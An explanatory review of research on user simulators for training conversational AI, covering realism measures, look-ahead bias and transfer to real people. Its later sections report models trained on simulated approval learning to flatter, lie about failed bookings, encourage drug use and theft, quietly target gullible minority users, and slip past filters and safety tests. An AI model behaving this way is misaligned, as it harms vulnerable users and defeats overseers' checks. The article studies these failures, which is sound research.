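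Consistency matters for relational norms because a tutor can't learn to respond to a pupil's difficulties if those difficulties keep changing at random. But people contradict themselves, and Phan and colleagues deliberately train their simulator to do so at times. People also change for good reasons. A patient who feels hopeless at the start of a conversation may feel less so by the end, and a pupil should eventually understand the lesson. A reward for consistency could discourage such changes unless the judge can tell them apart from mistakes.

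### Passing for a person

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader goal, rewarding simulators when their messages pass for a real user's. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In principle, such a reward covers any difference a judge can detect, including ones nobody thought to list.

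Phan and colleagues used a related measure, Turing distance, to compare simulators in tutoring and writing conversations. If a judge tells real and simulated conversations apart with an accuracy of a percent, the distance is

|a − 50|.

A distance of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing, and 50 is the maximum. The researchers' own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, had the lowest distance, 38.7, which means the judge was right about 89% of the time. GPT-5.5 had a distance of 48.7, even though its interaction style received a slightly higher similarity rating than MIMESIS-9B's. Matching the obvious features of someone's style is evidently not enough to fool a judge.

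*ConvApparel* similarly found that a program trained to detect simulated shoppers caught nearly all of them, including those based on real customers' conversations. It could recognize them by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. A simulated user's unlimited patience matters a lot when a model is learning tact, though flawless grammar may matter little. A single detection score doesn't show which kind of clue the detector relied on.

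### Adding unspoken thoughts

Users don't say everything they think. Someone who finds an answer useless may rephrase the question without saying why. A simulator trained only on messages has to infer the reasons behind them.

Phan and colleagues found that this kind of training can also make a model reason much less. Before training, their 9-billion-parameter model typically wrote 540 words of private reasoning before answering questions in a role-playing test called MISTAKES, and scored 60.7. After learning from users' messages, it typically wrote 56 words and scored 25.7. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 36.0 but cut the reasoning to a single word.

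To restore the reasoning, they used ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. MIMESIS-9B learned to write such a thought before each message, but it sends only the message to the assistant. Its score on the same test rose to 63.0. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but their reports are better evidence of those reasons than thoughts another model made up.

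The researchers then trained the simulator to produce 13 troublesome behaviors that GPT-5.6 had identified in ThoughtTrace. By far the most common, with 41% of the instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late, not answering the assistant's questions, and blaming it for failing to guess something. The simulator practiced them as a customer talking to a support agent, and a judge scored each episode:

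reward = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward combines four scores: how clearly the behavior appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable point (p), how natural it is (n) and how consistent it is with the facts of the case (c). With scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 4.0/5 = 0.8. It drops to 0.4 if the customer announces the behavior instead of showing it, as in "as a frustrated customer, I will now." At first, MIMESIS-9B announced the behavior in 41% of its episodes. In a third of the practice cases, the customer had no assigned behavior, so that the simulator wouldn't learn to be difficult all the time.

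Consistency counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulated customer that ignores the facts can still get a reward of 0.9. The training still raised the simulator's score from 73.9 to 80.2 on a version of the User-Sim Index without the survey ratings.

MIMESIS-9B can still overdo a trait. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp but is reluctant to share information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then provided them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details without hesitation, while MIMESIS-9B kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

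Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading assistant models played the customers. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same 63.6% for real people with a GPT-5.2 agent, and the two papers' figures for human behavior also match, so Phan and colleagues probably reused the earlier human results. If so, some of the gap of about 20 points may come from the stronger agent rather than from easier simulated customers.

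This also casts doubt on the finding that success rates with MIMESIS-9B were closest to those with people. A stronger agent would probably succeed with real people more than 63.6% of the time, so a simulator that reproduces the old figure may be too difficult.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) took a cheaper approach by having Gemini 3.1 Pro read real conversations and write what each user might have been thinking, along with a rating of the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5. They then trained simulators to produce the thought and the rating before the next message.

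For a mid-sized model, these ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings real people gave after tutoring and writing conversations. The correlation was 0.30 when the same model was only told to play a user. The ratings therefore reflect some of what people think, but they miss much of it.

### What agents learned from MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues also used MIMESIS-9B as a training partner. They trained one copy of a small agent, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with MIMESIS-9B. They tested both copies with nine held-out simulators in eight environments, three of which the agents had not trained in. The copy trained with MIMESIS-9B scored 29.54 on average, compared with 26.10 for the copy trained with GPT-5.5, and it scored higher with each of the nine simulators.

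The gain varied a lot by environment. The table gives averages across the test simulators for four of the environments. Each environment has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a hidden mathematical rule | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| Customer service | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
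| Persuasion | 44.1 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| Clarifying a vague request | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 |

The persuasion figures leave out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user. Training with MIMESIS-9B helped most with the hidden-rule puzzle, which has little to do with social behavior. In customer service, it was only slightly better than training with GPT-5.5. In persuasion, training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse, while training with MIMESIS-9B barely changed it. The improvement in clarifying vague requests is more relevant to conversation with people, especially since the agents hadn't practiced that task, but no people took part in any of these tests.

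The simulator's thoughts can also help the agent directly. After an episode, another model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that can see this note then calculates how likely it would have been to produce each word of the original reply. Training gives each word the weight

g = σ(β × (log p₁ − log p₀)),

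where p₁ is the word's probability with the note, p₀ is its probability without it, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Phan and colleagues set β to 5. If the note doubles a word's probability, the weight is 32/33, or about 0.97. If the note halves the probability, the weight is about 0.03. The agent thus learns mostly from the parts of its reply that still look good in hindsight. This raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09.

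A coach with access to a simulated user's thoughts could also teach an agent to satisfy wishes that only simulated users have. The agent improved with all nine test simulators, which makes this less likely, but the simulators may share wishes that real users don't have.

### Meeting an unfamiliar assistant

Training changes how a model behaves, so its simulated partner soon receives replies unlike those in the conversations the partner learned from. A simulator that imitates those conversations very well can still respond unrealistically to the new replies.

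*ConvApparel* tested this with more than 4,000 conversations about shopping for clothes. Participants talked with either a helpful assistant or one designed to be confusing and bad at searching, without knowing that there were two. They later reported how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each turn. The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the helpful assistant and had the simulators talk to the bad assistant.

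A role-play simulator stayed polite and patient. A fine-tuned simulator and one that was given examples of similar real conversations at each turn both became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people did. These two had apparently learned something general about how shoppers respond to poor service. The human participants were paid contractors who knew they were testing a prototype, so real customers might have been less forgiving.

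Tennenholtz and colleagues show how a common way of training simulators can prevent this kind of adaptation. Developers often have a language model read a whole conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated." The simulator then learns to produce the user's messages from the label. But the user may have become frustrated because the assistant in that conversation gave bad answers. The label contains information about what happened later in the conversation, and the simulator learns to act on it from the start. The simulated user may then get frustrated even with a much better assistant. The researchers call this problem look-ahead bias.

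They illustrate it with an assistant that can recommend one of two products. Users buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A simulator trained on these conversations, with the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy," will therefore use each label half the time. If a new assistant always recommended the first product, real users would buy 80% of the time, but simulated users would still buy 50% of the time because the label determines the outcome in advance.

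A simulated partner whose reaction is fixed in advance would make training pointless. If a simulated friend is labeled as ending up hurt, they will be hurt however tactfully the model speaks, so the model will get no reward for tact.

The problem gets worse in longer conversations. At each turn, the researchers divide the probability that a real user would write a particular message by the probability that the simulator would write it. A perfect simulator would always give a ratio of 1. They prove that if this ratio has a variance of at least η at every turn, the variance of the product of the ratios over T turns is at least

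(1 + η)^T − 1.

With η = 0.1, this is 0.21 after two turns and 1.59 after ten. Small mismatches can therefore make long simulated conversations very unreliable.

The researchers propose three remedies. Developers can label only what was true before the conversation began, such as the user's goal or general patience. They can have the simulator update the user's mood and intentions at each turn, using only what has happened so far. Or they can show the simulator the new assistant's instructions to indicate how it behaves.

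The second and third remedies were tested on conversations about buying shoes. The simulators were trained on conversations with nine assistants, then paired with four new ones. The table shows how they responded to one of the new assistants, which gave very short answers.

| User | Words per turn | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Simulator with a label from the whole conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% |
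| The same, plus the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% |
| Simulator that updates its state each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% |
| The same, plus the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% |

The two remedies together brought the simulator very close to real people on both measures. These tests used models trained to imitate the original assistants, so the match might be less close with the originals.

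Updating the user's state worked less well in general chat. It shortened the average conversation from 7.4 turns to 4.8, close to the average of 4.3 for real users. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, while the improved simulator did so in only 30%, about the same as the standard one.

Developers also have to give up some control. They can ask for an impatient customer, but they can't decide in advance that the customer will lose their temper, because that should depend on what the assistant does.

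### How a low-scoring simulator can be a good training partner

UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. Yet Suh and colleagues, in an experiment that included a test with 283 people, found that fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants than role-play simulators did. These findings are compatible because the two studies used their simulators for different purposes.

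A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions containing names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM-8B learned to work from a general statement of the user's goal, and it trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, not on calls to an airline. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that specialized simulators have trouble following task instructions.

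UserLM-8B lost most of its points on communication style, where it scored 30.8, and disclosure of information, where it scored 50.8. It scored 80.0 on reactions to errors, ahead of GPT-4o's 72.4. Its weaknesses matter less in general chat, where the simulator needs only a broad goal.

A simulator that learns from human messages can still score well. Phan and colleagues tested Osim-8B, another simulator trained on real conversations, on the version of the index without survey ratings. It scored 80.4, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5.

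A simulated user also doesn't need to resemble people in every way, as long as it responds to good and bad replies roughly as they would. For example, odd wording matters little if the simulated user reveals its request bit by bit, which gives the assistant a reason to ask questions.

The benefit may be small, however. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained a small assistant with different simulated users, using the same judge for rewards. They then had Gemini check its answers against lists of requirements for real users' tasks.

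| Simulated user in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8% |
| Role-play simulator | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned simulator with unspoken thoughts | 41.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training with any simulated user. More realistic simulated users added about a percentage point, which is close to the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant. The test scored individual replies, so it would have missed most of what a realistic partner could teach about handling a whole conversation.

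## What can a model learn to exploit?

A model trained with simulated partners can learn to exploit the partner's predictable habits, the judge's tastes, and weaknesses that real people also have. More realistic partners make predictable habits harder to exploit, but they reproduce human weaknesses more faithfully. The evidence comes from customer service, sales pitches, and short conversations about personal problems and politics. Most of it involves only simulated people.

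### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

In an invented example, writers show their drafts to an assistant, which can respond with flattery or candor. The table shows how often simulated and real writers approve of each.

| Reply | Simulated writers | Real writers | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 95% | 55% | +40 points |
| Candor | 60% | 65% | −5 points |

If approval is the reward, training increases flattery until the assistant flatters almost everyone. Approval from simulated users rises to 95%, but approval from real users falls to 55%, 10 points below what the assistant would get by always being candid. The writers also miss criticism they needed, a loss that approval doesn't measure.

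A check before training might not reveal the problem. Suppose the assistant starts out flattering in 10% of its replies. Average approval is then

simulated: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%

real: 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 65 = 64.0%.

The simulator looks accurate to within half a point, but training then pushes the assistant toward the replies that the simulator overrates by 40 points. How the errors differ between replies matters more than their size. A simulator that approved of flattery 85% of the time and candor 95% of the time would overrate both by 30 points, but training would still favor candor.

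Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the same problem for learned simulators in general. Developers usually train a simulator to predict well on average, but a model that practices in it seeks out whatever pays best. A simulator can be right 99% of the time and still fail at one crucial step, which the model learns to reach again and again. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ that does best in its worst case:

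min over M̂ of the max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

Here V(π, M) is the average total reward that behavior π earns in the real world, and V(π, M̂) is what it earns in the simulator. One algorithm searches for the behavior with the largest gap between the two, which in the example would be flattery, and another corrects the simulator for that behavior.

Dann and colleagues tested this on control tasks, where it reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. In conversation, each correction would require real people's reactions to the model's latest way of exploiting the simulator. Phan and colleagues instead keep MIMESIS-9B fixed while an agent trains with it, so the agent can exploit any flaw in the simulator throughout training.

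Errors can also build up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that the gap between real and simulated total reward is at most

R × (H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1)),

where H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and each δ measures how far the simulated user's reactions differ from a real user's at that turn. Early errors count most because they affect everything that follows. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum in brackets is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. This is an upper limit, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

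Work in robotics shows that a simulator can get better at prediction and worse as a place to train. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so that walking controllers can be trained inside it. Singh trained 18 copies of the network further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed to walk properly. The audit covered only one robot, in a physics model rather than on hardware, and it doesn't show that every failure came from exploitation.

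### Predictable partners

*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, and varied that model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 0.1, the customer was too predictable, responding in much the same way every time. The agent trained with it earned higher rewards, and sooner, than an agent trained at a temperature of 1.0, but its results got worse on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench.

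The reward in this experiment depended on whether the final database was correct, so the agent couldn't raise it by persuading a judge. The paper's explanation is that an agent can learn phrases that draw extra hints or favorable replies from a particular simulator. A more varied customer responds less reliably to the same phrase.

A model can also exploit simulated users that are too agreeable. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that simulated users made by prompting often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one. These users must be given the right answer to react to mistakes, so a model can earn its reward by getting them to reveal it. When the researchers fine-tuned the simulated users on real conversations, the models trained with them did better.

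*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, found a related problem in general conversation. The models were more sycophantic than the real people they talked to, but simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and became more so as the conversation went on. Simulated users also sought a personal relationship to the same high degree however the model responded, whereas real users and models influenced each other.

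Making simulated users more realistic directly addresses this kind of exploitation. If a simulated writer rejects bad edits as often as real writers do, the model gains less from making them. Training with several different partners may also help, because a trick that works on one may fail on the others.

### The judge's tastes

A realistic partner helps little if the judge rewards the wrong behavior. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations as a person would, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a judge. The models learned to write implausibly long replies, confirm details that nobody had questioned, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Some offered several alternative replies in parentheses.

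The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models learned new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which was too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge may well be harder to fool, but these models were never trained against Claude, so the comparison doesn't show which tricks they would have learned if they had been. Testing with other judges, as SOTOPIA-RL did, helps only if the judges reward different things.

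### Weaknesses that people really have

In a variant of the invented example, real writers approve of flattery 70% of the time and candor 65% of the time, even though the flattered writers produce worse essays. A perfect simulator would give the same figures, so the model would still learn to flatter, just as it would from real writers.

Simulated writers who are immune to flattery would be less realistic, but training with them might produce a better assistant. Developers could also change the reward, for example by scoring the essay after the writer revises it, much as Liang and colleagues used hindsight ratings in simulated shopping.

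*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied audiences that reward persuasion. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each compared two messages, explained their thoughts and chose one of the messages. The models trained on the winning messages and, in one version, also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. The audience read standalone messages and had no conversation with the models.

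GPT-4o then checked new messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results for the version that learned from the audience's thoughts.

| Harmful content | Qwen before → after | Llama before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False product claims | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
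| Social media disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The rate went up in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, while simulated customers had preferred it about 55.9% of the time. Training still increased false claims, even though the simulated customers' overall preference rate closely matched people's.

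But false claims rose by only about a third of a percentage point in those pitches, so they can't explain most of people's preference. People may have found the new pitches better written. The result shows that dishonesty can grow as a side effect even when the simulator is accurate, but it's weak evidence that people reward dishonesty itself.

### Training on simulated approval

An earlier experiment produced much more extreme behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, in four settings.

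| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling or drug use, and wants encouragement to continue | To encourage the behavior and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
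| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for these conversations, which lasted one or two turns. Training worked as follows:

1. The trained model replies to a batch of openings.
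2. Another language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by how likely the model considers each rating. If it gives a 7 a probability of 50%, an 8 30% and a 9 20%, the score is 7.7.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. The process then starts again with the updated model.

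In the advice setting, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the harmful action. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan, described the theft as a temporary loan and advised her how to avoid getting caught. In the booking setting, a model might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

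The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the behavior also carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings.

### Why 2% of users can be enough

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would value hard truths, so they divided the users into "gameable" ones, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who didn't. The model also received notes about each user, like an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

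Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave gameable users harmful replies about as often as it did when they made up a larger share of users.

In a version with 10% gameable users, the researchers tested the model on two copies of the same simulated user, a man who had stopped using methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it challenged his belief that he needed the drug for work.

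An invented calculation shows why the small number of gameable users doesn't protect them. Suppose gameable users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and caution 40% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and caution 80%. With 2% gameable users, average approval is:

| Strategy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 10 | 11.6% |
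| Caution everyone | 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 80 | 79.2% |
| Encourage only gameable users | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 80 | 80.2% |

Targeting the gameable minority gives the highest average. The advantage shrinks as that minority gets smaller but never disappears, because the model loses nothing with other users. For a model that couldn't tell users apart, encouraging everyone would raise the average only if more than 58% of users were gameable.

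The model also needs enough examples to learn from. In a blog post of the same title, the researchers argue that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. If a service had ratings from a million conversations and 2% were gameable, the model would have 20,000 examples to learn from.

The clue that identifies these users can be arbitrary. In one follow-up experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

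In another follow-up, the notes and opening messages contained no clues, so the model had to identify gameable users from their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Half the users were gameable in both of these experiments, so the results don't show how well the model would find a 2% minority from such clues.

An assistant acting as a tutor or friend would need to remember a person to treat them well, just as a human tutor or friend does. That memory would also give it many ways to recognize which users reward bad behavior.

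### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. But the model scored better on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them. They tried general instructions, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in some versions used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well everywhere, for two reasons.

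In the booking setting, the filter caught lies about successful bookings, so the model stopped telling them and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this subtler manipulation, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and explicit instructions that hiding an error was deceptive.

In therapy talk, the filter detected most harmful replies and was rejecting almost all the conversations by the end of training, but the model still became harmful. According to the researchers, slightly encouraging replies passed the filter and got better ratings than neutral ones, and the model extended the pattern to extreme encouragement. The filter would have blocked most of these replies if it had checked them before they reached users, so it was more useful as a final check than for cleaning the training data.

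Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model changed its response to a quiz question when the user suggested an answer, and whether it gave more favorable feedback on work the user claimed to like or to have written. Another test measured toxic language. Training often had little effect on these scores, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the difference from the original model disappeared. The test questions didn't contain the clues that triggered the harmful behavior.

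One of the researchers guessed that adding those clues to the tests would reveal much more sycophancy, but they hadn't tried it when the post appeared. Developers would also need to know which clues to add, and few would think of a favorite color.

The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the model to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and the model concluded that they were wrong.

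*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models in conversations about public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants change their beliefs or decisions. These measures are closer to actual harm than a sycophancy quiz is, but a small study could still miss targeting, because a group of 100 participants would include only about two people from a 2% minority.

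### Were the results built in?

The obvious objection to the experiments by Williams and colleagues is that the researchers created the exploitable users themselves. They told one language model to write gullible characters and another to rate replies as those characters would, then showed that harmful replies got good ratings. The booking tool also failed every time, and harmful actions led to good experiences.

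The researchers agree that parts of the design are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result matters for this argument because it means that this can happen even if most users don't behave like the simulated ones. The researchers also give reasons to expect some real users to reward bad behavior: people like to hear that they're right, rate replies before the consequences appear, and can't see everything an assistant does.

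This reply is strongest for the booking setting. Anyone who can't see that a booking failed may give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation, whatever their personality. It's weaker for therapy conversations, where nobody knows how many people would reward encouragement to use drugs, or how consistently. Real ratings are also probably noisier than those of a model told to play a gullible person, so the pattern might be harder to learn.

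The experiments also can't fully separate human weaknesses from quirks of the simulator. Llama-3-8B-Instruct may simulate approval of encouragement in cases where even a very dependent person would be alarmed. The researchers didn't test real users because repeated training on their feedback would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

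The flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 was a milder version of the problem in a real product, though OpenAI didn't report that the update singled out a vulnerable minority. El and Zou found that dishonesty can increase even with a simulated audience that nobody had told to be gullible. But their models wrote one message for everyone, so the study didn't test targeting.

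## Do the gains carry over to new partners and real people?

Gains from training with simulated partners sometimes carry over to real people, depending largely on the choice of partner. In one experiment, people preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant, but did not prefer one trained with a basic role-play simulator. In another research group's work, role-play training did raise people's average ratings, but only slightly. The most detailed human evidence comes from people getting help with a short piece of writing. Tests with new simulated partners also cover general chat, customer service and games.

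### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with four user simulators built from a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They changed only the simulator between copies.

- The basic role-play simulator writes every user message itself. Its instructions tell it to save effort, make vague requests at first and occasionally get things wrong.
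- The role-play simulator with real openings has the same instructions, but each episode starts with a message that a real person sent to ChatGPT.
- The role-play simulator with personas also starts from a real message. It receives a randomly chosen description, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations. It too starts from a real message.

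Each assistant was trained over roughly 100,000 episodes. A study with 283 people then compared the original assistant with two of the trained ones.

Each participant had to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and chose a topic from a list. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the reply they picked. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices. A tie counts as half a win:

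win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / choices

With 50 wins, 16 ties and 34 losses, for example, the win rate is 58%.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play training against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against basic role-play training | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

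Training with the fine-tuned simulator clearly helped, although people still preferred the original assistant about 40% of the time. Role-play training produced no detectable gain, but the confidence interval doesn't rule out a small one.

In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, but some found its replies too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They liked the role-play-trained assistant's thorough, polished drafts, though many called it stiff and complained about its bullet points. The original assistant was concise but sometimes lost track of earlier details.

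The fine-tuned simulator started from real messages and the basic role-play simulator didn't, so some of the difference in the human study may come from the opening messages rather than the simulators themselves.

### Separating the effects of openings, personas and size

A test on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the training data, can separate these effects. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. Suh and colleagues used the majority vote of three judges that had played no part in training.

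| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. Most of the advantage therefore comes from what the simulator writes later in the conversation. Adding personas made little difference here. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of the time against the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

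The fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage over basic role-play in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where the assistant met 10 to 13 percentage points more of the requirements. The two methods did not differ significantly in math and programming. The researchers suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, whereas success in open-ended tasks depends more on working out what the user wants.

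Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the researchers also fine-tuned it on real users' messages.

| Model behind the simulator | Requirements met after role-play training with personas | Requirements met after training with a fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | – | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57.5% | – |
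| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | – | 64.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 59.2% | – |

The assistant trained with the largest role-play simulator won only 52.3% of the time against the one trained with the original, even though Qwen3 is a newer and more capable model family than Qwen2.5. A stronger model may write more fluently without acting more like a user. A larger model can use its extra capacity to predict real users better when it is fine-tuned.

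The team also found that simulators closer to real users in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation generally produced better assistants. Matching people's capitalization or average word length showed no such pattern. With so few simulators to compare, this is only a hint about what developers should prioritize.

All these results come from small assistants and conversations in English. Each combination of simulator and assistant had only one training run, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs. The main comparison gave the same ranking of simulators when repeated with an even smaller assistant, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It is unknown whether a much stronger assistant would gain as much.

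### Meeting a new simulated partner

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a held-out simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations, mostly with newer assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Partner in the test | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
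|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because a cooperative partner raises every assistant's score. When tested with the basic role-play simulator, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. A developer who tested only with the basic simulator would conclude that the two assistants were equally good. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5.

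The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did best in every row, including with three role-play simulators not used in its training. Phan and colleagues found similar transfer to new simulators in agents trained with MIMESIS-9B.

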